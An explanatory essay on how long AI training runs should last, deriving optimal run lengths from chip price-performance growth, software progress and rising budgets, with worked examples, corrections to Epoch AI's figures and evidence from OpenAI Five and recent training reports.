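# How long an AI training run should last: limits derived from compute per dollar under a deadline

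## Compute per dollar, deadlines and what is being limited

A developer with a fixed budget for an AI model and a deadline for finishing it has to decide when to buy chips and start training. If it waits a year, the same money will buy faster chips and it will probably know better ways of training, but it will have a year less to train. The start date that gets the most out of the budget falls somewhere between now and the deadline, and it determines how long the training run lasts.

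In August 2022, the research organisation Epoch AI published *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues), which turned this choice into a short mathematical model of timing. In 2025, Epoch AI redid the calculation with newer growth rates and got a maximum length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Forecasters want such a figure because longer runs have been one source of growth in the computation behind leading models, and a limit on length would end that source of growth. The figure is also useful in regulation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that periodic inspections of data centres could miss a sufficiently fast run.

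### How a training run uses compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, work backwards to find how each parameter should change to make the output less wrong, and apply the changes. A training run is this loop from first step to last, and its length, L, is the wall-clock time it takes, including stoppages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual length for leading systems at two to four months.

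The computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Few developers publish a total, but anyone who knows the hardware can work one out. The European Commission (2025) gives the standard formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, who need it because the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

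training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × running time

If the number of chips changes during the run, one applies the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and adds the results. The count excludes experiments whose only contribution is what the staff learned from them. The timing model also excludes the research leading up to the run, because it measures time from the start of the run.

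Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is close to 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles the speed. No large run gets near the peak, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 percent for language models, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large distributed runs.

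These corrections can be large. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model (the first and usually the longest stage of training, on a broad mass of text) on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Running at that peak throughout, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But utilization averaged 18 percent, and only 77 percent of the time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The job had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and the cluster did other work for 1.7 days. With both corrections, the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the full-speed figure.

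The same report also lets us check the estimate using parameters and tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10 percent, and the Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30 percent. Using the 21.9 days without the 77 percent would have given an estimate about 40 percent too high.

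The term "run" can also be ambiguous, as it is for Beam. After pretraining Beam, Reflection used around 10,500 chips for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A run length that covers only pretraining is therefore not comparable with one that covers everything up to release. The timing model has a single run with a single start date, so anyone who applies it to a model like Beam must first choose which stages to count.

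The factors in the formula multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes the growth in training compute for leading language models to more chips, longer training and better chips. Of these, longer training is different because a developer who already owns the chips pays extra only for things like electricity and staff. Under a deadline, though, a developer can train for longer only by starting sooner, which means buying older chips.

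### What a dollar buys, and how fast that changes

Price-performance, H(t), is the computing speed per dollar of hardware bought at time t, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues used a value of about 6.3 × 10¹⁰ for 2022. Multiplying H(t) by running time gives the compute per dollar, in FLOP/$. At the 2022 value, a dollar's worth of hardware running at peak speed would perform 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a year and half that in six months.

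The timing model leaves out utilization, which would scale these numbers down. This doesn't change how the plans rank as long as a run that starts later achieves the same utilization as one that starts now, because utilization then reduces every option by the same factor. The size of the budget doesn't change the ranking either, because for any fixed budget, the plan with the most compute per dollar also has the most compute.

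All this assumes that the developer buys its chips rather than paying for them by the hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller project to train a language model of that name, gives totals of about 250,000 chip-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, at an estimated cost of €500,000 assuming €2 an hour. That is 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per euro. Running the same chips for longer would not improve the ratio, since each further hour costs another €2. An owner, however, pays for the chips at the outset, so every further day of running raises the compute obtained per dollar.

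Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. The timing model uses a continuous growth rate, g, defined so that performance per dollar is multiplied by e^(g × t) after t years. Since the multiple after one year is 1.49, g = ln 1.49, or about 0.40 per year. After six months the multiple is e^0.20, or about 1.22. The rate can also be calculated from the trend's doubling time of 1.7 years, which gives ln 2 / 1.7, or about 0.41 per year, with the difference due to rounding.

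The rate is below 0.49 because growth compounds within the year, and the gap is wide for fast trends. A quantity that triples every year grows by 200 percent a year, but its g is only 1.10. Converting to g is useful because when trends multiply each other, their rates add. Here g_H is the rate for hardware price-performance, g_I is the rate for investment, meaning the money available for a run, and g_S is the rate for software.

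Improvements in software need a definition separate from compute per dollar. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish price-performance, which is the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a model gets from a given number of operations. Both have improved, and together they can greatly reduce the cost of training. In their example, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

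Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Many writers call it algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may come from data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If new methods need a third of the compute that last year's methods did, then a training run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP now has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to last year's methods.

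The choice between the two measures can reverse the decision about when to start. Take a developer whose deadline is two years away, and suppose that over the coming year chips improve by half per dollar and methods improve threefold. Starting now gives 24 months of running at today's price-performance. Waiting a year gives 12 months at one and a half times that, which is equivalent to 18, so on hardware alone the wait is a mistake. Add the better methods, and the 18 become 54. (The developer who starts now is assumed to keep today's methods to the end.)

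Multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor gives only a rough measure of effective compute, because that works only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The evidence so far is against it, at least for some important methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

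This may not be too serious for a developer choosing between start dates, since the candidate runs have the same budget and their compute differs by a small factor. The estimate of g_S is more vulnerable to error, because it comes from comparing models over years in which runs also grew enormously. Part of the apparent progress over time may therefore come from larger runs, and a developer who waits without scaling up would not get that part.

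### From the best length to the longest run

People discussing "the longest training run" tend to conflate three quantities. The first is the most compute per dollar that a developer can obtain by the deadline, measured in FLOP/$, which depends on both how good chips are and how fast they improve. The second is the optimal run length, the number of months at which that maximum occurs. In the basic version of the timing model, it depends only on growth rates. The third is the longest run that anyone will actually attempt, which depends on how developers behave.

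The timing model calculates the maximum and the optimal length, but the longest run is an inference. Sevilla and colleagues imagine many laboratories starting runs at different times. They argue that in any given quarter, the model with the most compute will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the optimal length, and laboratories that trained for much shorter or much longer will be outclassed. This can happen even if no laboratory has a deadline in mind or has done the calculation. They then assume that the models with the most compute will also be the most impressive, and conclude that the optimal length is a good upper bound on how long impressive models will be trained.

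This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. The argument is strongest when competing laboratories have similar budgets, because a laboratory with twice its rivals' money can train for an inefficient length of time and still finish with the most compute. It also doesn't cover a university group that trains a small model for two years because it has only a few chips and is in no hurry.

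It is also not obvious why the optimum should be an upper bound. Competition of this kind penalises runs that are too short as well as runs that are too long, so on its own it should make leading runs cluster around the optimum, with some on either side. Treating the optimum as a ceiling requires separate reasons to expect shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues argue that unpredictable progress makes long commitments unattractive, that developers who rent have an incentive to start late and use more chips, and that hardware failures and bugs can force a team to throw away a half-finished run. These reasons seem reasonable, but the calculation that produces the number of months doesn't include any of them.

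Later works differ in how much they conclude from the model. Epoch AI's 2025 update calls runs longer than about nine months "sub-optimal", which is a claim about efficiency. Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla, cite the 2022 report for the belief that training is unlikely ever to last more than a year, which is a prediction about what developers will do. A leading model trained for fourteen months would be evidence against that prediction, but it would not show that the optimum was wrong, because its developer might have obtained more compute for the same money by starting later.

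## The basic model: when to start a run that must end on time

Whether delaying a run helps depends on how fast chips improve and how long the run would otherwise last. In the simplest version of the timing model, the developer has a fixed budget, spends all of it on chips on the day the run starts, and trains on those chips until the deadline. The price-performance of new chips grows at a steady, known rate, and training methods stay the same. If the budget grew or training methods improved over time, the best run would be much shorter.

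### The best start date

Price-performance at time t, counted in years from now, is

H(t) = H₀ × e^(g × t)

where H₀ is today's value and g is the growth rate. (This is g_H, but nothing else grows in the basic model, so the subscript can go.) A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T lasts T − S years, on chips bought at S. Its compute per dollar is therefore

F = H(S) × (T − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. To see which effect is larger, take the derivative of F with respect to S:

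dF/dS = g × H(S) × (T − S) − H(S) = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

H(S) is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. With more than 1/g years left, the bracket is positive and the developer gains by waiting. With less than that, it loses. F is largest when exactly 1/g years remain:

L = T − S = 1/g

Considering a one-month delay gives the same result. At g = 0.281, the rate that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, waiting a month provides about 2.4 percent more computing speed for the same money. If the run would last 60 months, the delay removes 1.7 percent of the training time, so the wait is worth it. If the run would last 24 months, the delay removes 4.2 percent, so the developer should start. The gain and loss are equal at about 43 months, or 3.56 years.

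The best run length, 1/g years, doesn't depend on H₀ or the budget. It doesn't depend on the deadline either, as long as the deadline is at least 1/g years away. Postponing the deadline by a year then postpones the best start date by a year. If the deadline is less than 1/g years away, the best start date has already passed, and the developer should start at once and train until the deadline.

The best achievable compute per dollar follows by putting this length back into F. Chips bought 1/g years before the deadline have 1/e, or 37 percent, of the price-performance of chips on sale at the deadline, and they run for 1/g years. So

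F* = H(T) / (e × g)

F* is the most FLOP per dollar that any set of chips bought on a single day can deliver by time T. Each year added to the deadline multiplies F* by e^g, a gain of 32 percent at the 2022 rate. Faster progress also raises F* if the deadline is more than 1/g years away, even though it shortens the best run.

### The 2022 example

The growth rate of 0.281 comes from a dataset of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI found that their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The optimal run length is always the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time.

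Sevilla and colleagues applied this to a developer with $1 billion and a deadline of 2030. The best start date is 3.56 years before the deadline, in mid-2026. The table compares this date with other start dates, taking each year to mean 1 January and assuming the chips always run at peak speed.

| Start of run | Run length (years) | Price-performance at start (FLOP/s per $) | Compute per dollar (FLOP/$) | Share of maximum |
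|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 65% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 85% |
| Mid-2026 | 3.56 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 100% |
| 2028 | 2 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 87% |
| 2029 | 1 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 58% |

The whole budget buys 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the optimum, or 10²⁸ at a more realistic utilization of 40 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

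The example is now best read as a historical illustration. Its formula implies a price-performance of 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's later data on chip sales, the average dollar spent then bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. Dividing by 16 gives 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, less than half of what the formula implies. Google's TPU v6e chip does reach 2.3 × 10¹¹, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. Overestimating the level of price-performance doesn't change the best start date, which depends only on the growth rate.

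The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time of performance per dollar ran from 2.24 to 2.72 years, which puts the optimal length between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The optimal length varies more with the choice of chips. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for processors commonly used for machine learning and every 2.95 years for the best processors available in each month, which gives optimal lengths of 3.0 and 4.3 years.

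### How much a badly timed run loses

The table also shows that the exact start date matters little. Starting in either 2024 or 2028 instead of mid-2026 reduces the compute by only about 14 percent, even though the 2024 run is three times as long as the 2028 run.

There is a simple formula for the loss. A run of length L that ends at T uses chips with price-performance H(T) × e^(−gL), so its compute per dollar is H(T) × L × e^(−gL). Dividing by F* gives

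F/F* = gL × e^(1 − gL)

The product gL is the run length divided by the optimal length. If a developer trains for half the optimal time, gL is 0.5 and the run reaches 82 percent of the maximum. At double the optimal time, it reaches 74 percent. These percentages are the same for every growth rate.

Near the optimal length, the fraction of compute lost is roughly half the square of the fractional error in length. A run that is 10 percent too long or too short therefore loses about 0.5 percent of its compute. Any length between 0.61 and 1.53 times the optimum gives at least 90 percent of the maximum compute. In the 2022 example, that range is 2.2 to 5.4 years.

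Larger errors in run length lose more compute, especially when the run is too long. Training for a quarter of the optimal time keeps 53 percent of the maximum compute, while training for four times the optimal time keeps only 20 percent. The shorter run loses compute mainly because it uses the chips so briefly, since they are only somewhat worse per dollar than those on sale at the deadline. The longer run uses older chips, which do less computation per dollar in every hour of training, and this penalty grows exponentially with the length of the run.

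The same formula applies to the 2025 figure of 8.6 months, which is based on effective compute because its growth rate includes software progress. A fourteen-month run would still get about 87 percent of the maximum effective compute per dollar. A developer with another reason to train that long, such as difficulty getting more chips, might well accept that loss. The loss of efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to be what stops developers from exceeding the optimum by a few months.

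### Developers without a deadline

Real developers often have no fixed deadline, and may let a run continue if the results are still improving. This matters because the model needs some limit on waiting. F* keeps growing as the deadline is set later, so a developer who cared only about compute per dollar would never start.

One answer is to fix the amount of computation instead and ask how to finish it soonest. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, did this in a half-joking paper from December 1999, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They considered a researcher with a fixed budget and a large calculation to run, who can either buy a computer now or spend some time "slacking" and then buy a faster one.

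Let N be the time the calculation would take on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits for a time s, the same money buys a computer that is e^(g × s) times as fast, and the calculation takes N × e^(−g × s). The total time until it finishes is

waiting time + running time = s + N × e^(−g × s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

1 − g × N × e^(−g × s) = 0, so N × e^(−g × s) = 1/g

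The left-hand side of the second equation is the running time, so a large calculation finishes soonest if the researcher waits until it would take 1/g on a new computer and then starts. That wait is ln(gN)/g. For a calculation that would take less than 1/g today, this formula gives a negative wait, so the researcher should start immediately.

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. If a calculation would take 41.2 months on today's computers, the best plan is to wait a year, then buy a computer and run the calculation for 26 months. It finishes more than three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

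This length is the same as the one for a fixed deadline because the plan that gives the most compute by a certain date also reaches that amount soonest. If another plan with the same budget could deliver as much a month earlier, running its chips for the remaining month would produce more compute by the original date, so the first plan would not have been the best. In the 2022 example, a developer who starts in January 2022 and trains until 2030 gets 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. One who waits until November 2024 to start reaches the same total by June 2028.

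The chemist Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, framed the calculation as a race between two research groups. One starts at once on the most powerful computer available and never upgrades it, while the other waits for a faster one. With the same growth rate as in the 1999 paper, the first group wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years. If the calculation would take the first group five years, a group that waits 1.8 years can finish in four years, including the wait. Frenkel called the calculation very oversimplified, but drew the practical lesson that nobody should buy a computer for a job that will take it several years.

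These versions replace one fixed quantity with another, so they don't cover developers who decide as they go along, without settling on a date or an amount of compute. For those developers, Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition between laboratories selects runs near the optimal length. This argument works without deadlines because models released in the same quarter finished training at about the same time. They therefore have roughly the same end date, and the formula for F ranks them by compute per dollar.

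The strength of this selection depends on how flat the optimum is. If three laboratories each spend $1 billion on runs that end in January 2030, then under the 2022 assumptions the one that trains for the optimal 3.56 years gets 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a second that trains for half as long gets 2.0 × 10²⁸, and a third that trains for twice as long gets 1.8 × 10²⁸. The second would have to spend 21 percent more to match the first, and the third 36 percent more. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the second laboratory, with 18 percent less compute, is only about six weeks behind the first, and the third, with 26 percent less, is about ten weeks behind.

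"Outclassed" is therefore too strong a word for laboratories whose runs are half or twice the optimal length. The selection argument is much stronger against extreme lengths, because a laboratory that trained for four times the optimal length would need five times its rivals' budget to match them.

The argument also depends on there being enough laboratories that some land near the optimum by chance. If only a handful can afford the largest runs, and all of them train for a small fraction of the optimal length, then the laboratory whose run used the most compute may just be the one that trained longest or spent most. Selection would not favor a run of near-optimal length in that case, because no laboratory attempted one. Historical data is needed to check whether the runs that laboratories attempt fit the model.

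### Why the optimum might be an upper bound

A better reason than competition for treating the optimum as an upper bound is that developers also value speed. The argument needs four premises:

1. The developer wants more compute for its money and would rather have it sooner.
2. Later chips give more FLOP/s per dollar, and the developer is able to buy them.
3. The developer buys chips for this run and uses the same ones from start to finish.
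4. Chips improve smoothly, so that even a slightly later start means slightly better chips.

Suppose the developer plans a run longer than 1/g. By premises 2 to 4, it could spend the same money a little later and have more compute by the same date. It could also stop once it reached the original amount of compute, and so finish early. By premise 1, it would prefer either option to the original plan. A developer that satisfies all four premises will therefore never choose a run longer than 1/g.

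The argument doesn't rule out runs shorter than 1/g. A developer that started as soon as it could can't move its start date earlier. Training for longer would give it more compute but delay the model, and it may reasonably prefer to have the model sooner. A developer with money to spare can also pay for speed. If a job would take 1/g on today's chips, buying twice as many would finish it in half the time at twice the cost per FLOP, or less if the chips have other uses afterwards. So a preference for speed can make runs shorter than the optimum, but not longer.

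This is a good argument for developers who meet its premises. Some developers don't, and they may do best with no limit on run length.

The clearest exception is a developer who can't buy more chips at any price. If waiting brings it no better hardware, g is zero for that developer, whatever happens in the wider market, and hardware sets no limit on run length. Only better training methods, or impatience, would give it a reason to keep the run short. Chinese companies may be moving towards this position. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for them to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The developer Moonshot AI rents most of its capacity abroad, and expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip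 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The time between releases includes much more than training, so we can't infer the length of its runs from this. But a developer with half the chips needs twice as long to do the same training, and waiting won't help if it can't get the new chips either.

Scarcity can have a milder form of this effect on any developer. The price of one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 rose 60 percent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and one startup could not find a suitable contract for 120 chips for a two-month run. A developer who had waited that year for cheaper H100s would have paid more for the same speed. The shortage may ease slowly, since a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.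 But these are rental prices for an older chip, and newer chips may offer more performance per dollar to anyone who can get them. A temporary shortage does more to weaken the case for waiting a few months than the case for waiting several years.

Premise 3 doesn't fit developers who already own enough chips, because those chips wouldn't get any better if they sat idle for a year. Epoch AI argues that hardware progress still matters because developers must choose between buying now and waiting each time they buy chips. That is true of new purchases, but a longer run on chips already in the data centre means giving up whatever else those chips could have been doing.

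Premise 4 fails because chips arrive in generations. Sevilla and colleagues expected this to change the optimal length by a few months at most. This can be checked with the calculation by Gottbrath and colleagues, in which waiting a time s before starting finishes a job sooner only if the job would otherwise take longer than s / (1 − e^(−g × s)). Suppose price-performance stays flat for two years and then jumps by 75 percent, which averages out to the 2022 growth rate. A developer who has just bought the latest chips should then wait for the next generation only if the job would take more than about 4.65 years. That is 13 months longer than the smooth model's limit of 3.56 years. In general, the limit rises by about half the time between generations.

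Physical limits also restrict how much speed a developer can buy, since extra chips shorten a run only if they can work together efficiently. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that this becomes difficult at about 10²⁸ FLOP with chips like the H100 and current techniques. Beyond that, utilization falls because the chips spend more time waiting for data. Delays in passing signals between chips make runs larger than about 10³¹ FLOP infeasible. The 2022 example, at 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is already past the first of these points. A developer who doubled its chips at that scale would cut its training time by less than half, and would have to weigh a longer run against more wasted hardware.

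## Rising budgets, better software and chips added during a run

The basic model, in which only hardware improves, gives an optimal length of 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues added rising budgets and better training methods to it, then considered the case where the developer can buy more chips during the run. Their 2022 growth rates were g_H = 0.281 for hardware, g_I = 1.03 for investment and g_S = 0.541 for software.

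| What improves over time | Can chips join mid-run? | Optimal length, L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 1/g_H | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software | No | 1/(g_H + g_S) | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, budgets | No | 1/(g_H + g_I) | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software, budgets | No | 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, budgets | Yes | 1/g_H | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software, budgets | Yes | Solved numerically | 10.2 months |

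### More reasons to wait

Suppose that a run uses the best methods known on its start date and keeps them to the end. If A(t) is the efficiency of the methods known at time t, the run's effective compute per dollar is

E = A(S) × H(S) × (T − S)

This has the same form as the basic model, except that the part that depends on waiting now grows at g_H + g_S. The optimal length is 1/(g_H + g_S) = 1/0.822, or 1.22 years. The software rate comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found a 44-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency over seven years, which gives g_S = ln 44 / 7 = 0.541. Their data came from computer vision, not language models. Sevilla and colleagues called this rate the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that some kinds of progress had been faster, which would make the optimal run shorter.

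Growing budgets shorten the optimal run in the same way as improving hardware. If I(t) is the money available at time t, a run that starts at S performs H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) operations. The optimal length is one over the sum of the hardware and budget growth rates, which is 1/1.31 years, or about 9.1 months. Adding software progress raises the sum to 1.85 and shortens the optimal length to 6.5 months.

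Sevilla and colleagues calculated g_I by subtracting hardware improvement from the growth in training compute. The compute used in large training runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, which they converted to a rate of 1.31. Subtracting 0.281 for hardware left 1.03, equivalent to budgets growing 2.8-fold a year. But this figure also includes any growth that came from longer runs, an effect they noted and thought was small. Epoch AI later estimated that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, a rate of 0.34. Removing that from g_I would raise the 9.1 months to about 12, though the two trends come from different sets of models.

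When rising budgets are included, the developer maximises total compute by the deadline rather than compute per dollar. The 9.1-month run gives the most total compute, even though, by the loss formula for the basic model, it gets only 47 percent as much per dollar as the 3.6-year run. This is because a developer that starts 2.8 years later has about 18 times as much to spend.

### Spending new money during the run

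The analysis so far assumes that a run can't benefit from money that arrives after it starts. If the developer can spend that money on more chips and add them to the run, it has less reason to delay the start. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping, although in their formula the old chips stay in use alongside the new ones. With a fixed budget, adding chips during the run doesn't help, because there is a single best date to spend all the money.

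Let I(t) now be all the money the developer has received by time t, so that new money arrives at a rate of I′(t) = g_I × I(t). The developer spends everything it has at S, and after that spends each dollar as it arrives. By the deadline the run has performed

F = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

where the integral runs from S to T. The first term is the work of the initial chips. The integral adds up the work of all later purchases, each of which runs from its purchase date, u, to the deadline.

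If the developer starts slightly later, the first term changes at the rate H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I) × (T − S) − 1], just as it did without swapping. But the integral now starts later too, and loses H(S) × I(S) × g_I × (T − S). Together these give

dF/dS = H(S) × I(S) × [g_H × (T − S) − 1]

The investment rate has cancelled, and the optimal length is 1/g_H again, or 3.6 years.

It cancels because a delay doesn't change when new money is spent or what it buys. A developer that waits a month can put that month's income into its initial purchase, but if it had started earlier, it would have spent that income in the same month on the same chips. The delay only affects the money the developer already had, and the trade-off for that money is the same as in the basic model.

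Budget growth, however, makes it much less important to start on the best date. At the 2022 rates, the budget grows 39-fold over 3.6 years, and the initial chips do only about 6 percent of the computing. A two-year run gets 98 percent of the maximum compute and a one-year run gets 82 percent, compared with 58 percent for a one-year run in the basic model. The 3.6-year run would also end on a cluster about 84 times as fast as the one it started on, and it is hard to see how one model could suit both clusters. So the result is good evidence that rising budgets alone don't require short runs, but a poor guide to how long to train.

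### Adding chips but keeping the old methods

In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that Sebastian DeLorenzo had developed, in which new chips can join the run but its methods are fixed at the start. The quantity to maximise is A(S) × F, with F as above. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/(g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

There is no algebraic solution for L, but the answer is easy to check. With the 2022 rates, the equation becomes

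0.397 × L + 0.324 × (e^(1.311 × L) − 1) = 1

At 10.2 months (L = 0.85), the two terms are 0.337 and 0.664, which add up to 1.001. The total is 0.973 at 10 months and 1.118 at 11 months, so 10.2 months is right. The equation also gives the earlier results, 1/(g_H + g_S) if budgets don't grow and 1/g_H if software doesn't improve.

Budget growth no longer cancels out here, and it shortens the optimal length from 14.6 months to 10.2. A growing budget still gives the developer no reason to delay buying chips. But it means more computing will eventually run on the methods chosen at the start, so it is worth waiting longer for good ones.

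### The headline figure and the corrections

Sevilla and colleagues open their report by claiming that training runs will probably last less than 14–15 months. This matches the 1.22 years (14.6 months) in their scenario where hardware and software improve but budgets don't grow. They seem to reason that adding chips during a run makes rising budgets irrelevant to its length, so only improvements in hardware and software matter.

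Under the 2026 equation, the ability to add chips during a run doesn't justify leaving out rising budgets if methods are fixed at the start. On the report's own assumptions, the limit for a developer that can add chips is 10.2 months, but the headline figure hasn't changed. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 8.6 months has the same problem, because it uses the hardware and software scenario and leaves out budgets on the grounds that developers can add chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

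Sevilla and colleagues have also corrected errors in two of the scenarios. They corrected the one with hardware and rising budgets in September 2022, and the one with all three trends in June 2023, after a reader, Nick Gabrieli, noticed a mistake. In the three-trend sum, they had used 3.84 for g_I instead of 1.03, which gave a total of 4.66 and an optimal length of 2.5 months. A rate of 3.84 would mean that budgets grew more than 46-fold every year. The copy they posted on LessWrong still gives 2.5 months.

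The corrected report still has some old figures in its text. It puts the limit at under 3 months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware, and its conclusion gives a range of 2.5 months to 3.6 years. Both the 3-month limit and the 2.5-month lower bound should be 6.5 months. The range for developers who can upgrade, given as 1.2 to 3.6 years, should start at 10.2 months. The results table is up to date, so its figures are the ones to quote.

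### Can a run adopt better methods after it starts?

The fixed-methods assumption makes a large difference. Imagine the opposite extreme, where a developer can adopt every improvement as soon as it appears, at no cost and without losing what the model has already learned. A dollar spent on chips at time u then provides H(u) multiplied by the integral of A(t) from u to T. The purchase date that maximises this gives

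L = ln(1 + g_S/g_H) / g_S

which is 2.0 years at the 2022 rates. If chips can join mid-run, budget growth cancels again, so the comparison is with 10.2 months. (The answer is less than 3.6 years because computing done late in the run uses better methods and is worth more, which favours having newer chips at that point.)

Several commenters on LessWrong thought real runs would be closer to this extreme. Developers already regularly save a run's state in case of a crash, and they can resume from it on new hardware or with a changed learning method. One commenter argued that an existing run can benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one. New Nvidia designs come about every two years and are mostly incremental, so little changes within a single run.

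Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, replied that upgrading is possible but has drawbacks. Besides being faster, new chips may have twice the memory or run a new number format at high speed. This changes the best model shape and batch size, so a model designed for the old chips will use the new ones less well. Changing methods halfway through might also do lasting damage that nobody notices, so that the model never matches one trained from scratch, however long training continues. Gwern expected the size of these drawbacks to depend on the kind of progress. If chips stayed much the same and most gains came from data, a developer might keep upgrading one model indefinitely, but a radically different number format could make the old model worthless.

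Gwern's main example was OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe its training in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a single run lasting from June 2018 to April 2019. During those ten months they changed the network, the training process and the version of the game. Each time, they converted the old parameters into a new network that played at the same level, then continued training. They call this surgery, and they did it more than twenty times, not counting many failed attempts.

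OpenAI afterwards trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final network design and game version. Rerun needed about 150 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, roughly 20 percent of the 770 used for the original. (A petaFLOP/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.) It won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. OpenAI says the training took two months, although the dates it gives are less than four weeks apart.

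The fivefold difference overstates how much extra compute surgery required. OpenAI Five spent much of its compute on older versions of the game and on experiments with settings, and Rerun depended on what the team learned from them. A rival could have started late with the same advantage only if those lessons were public. Surgery was also faster than starting over after every change, which Berner and colleagues roughly estimate would have taken 40 months. But the timing model compares the upgraded run with one later start, and for that comparison it is more worrying that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. More compute might not have closed that gap. It is unclear whether the same would happen to a language model, since OpenAI Five was a small network of a different design, with about 159 million parameters.

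### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Moving a run to different chips takes little time. *LiveR* (2026), a paper on changing the number of chips during training, reports that most production systems still stop the run and relaunch it, which takes minutes. *DynaTrain* (2026) moved models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters to an entirely new set of chips in 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. These are small models, but even an hour's stoppage would hardly matter in a run that lasts months.

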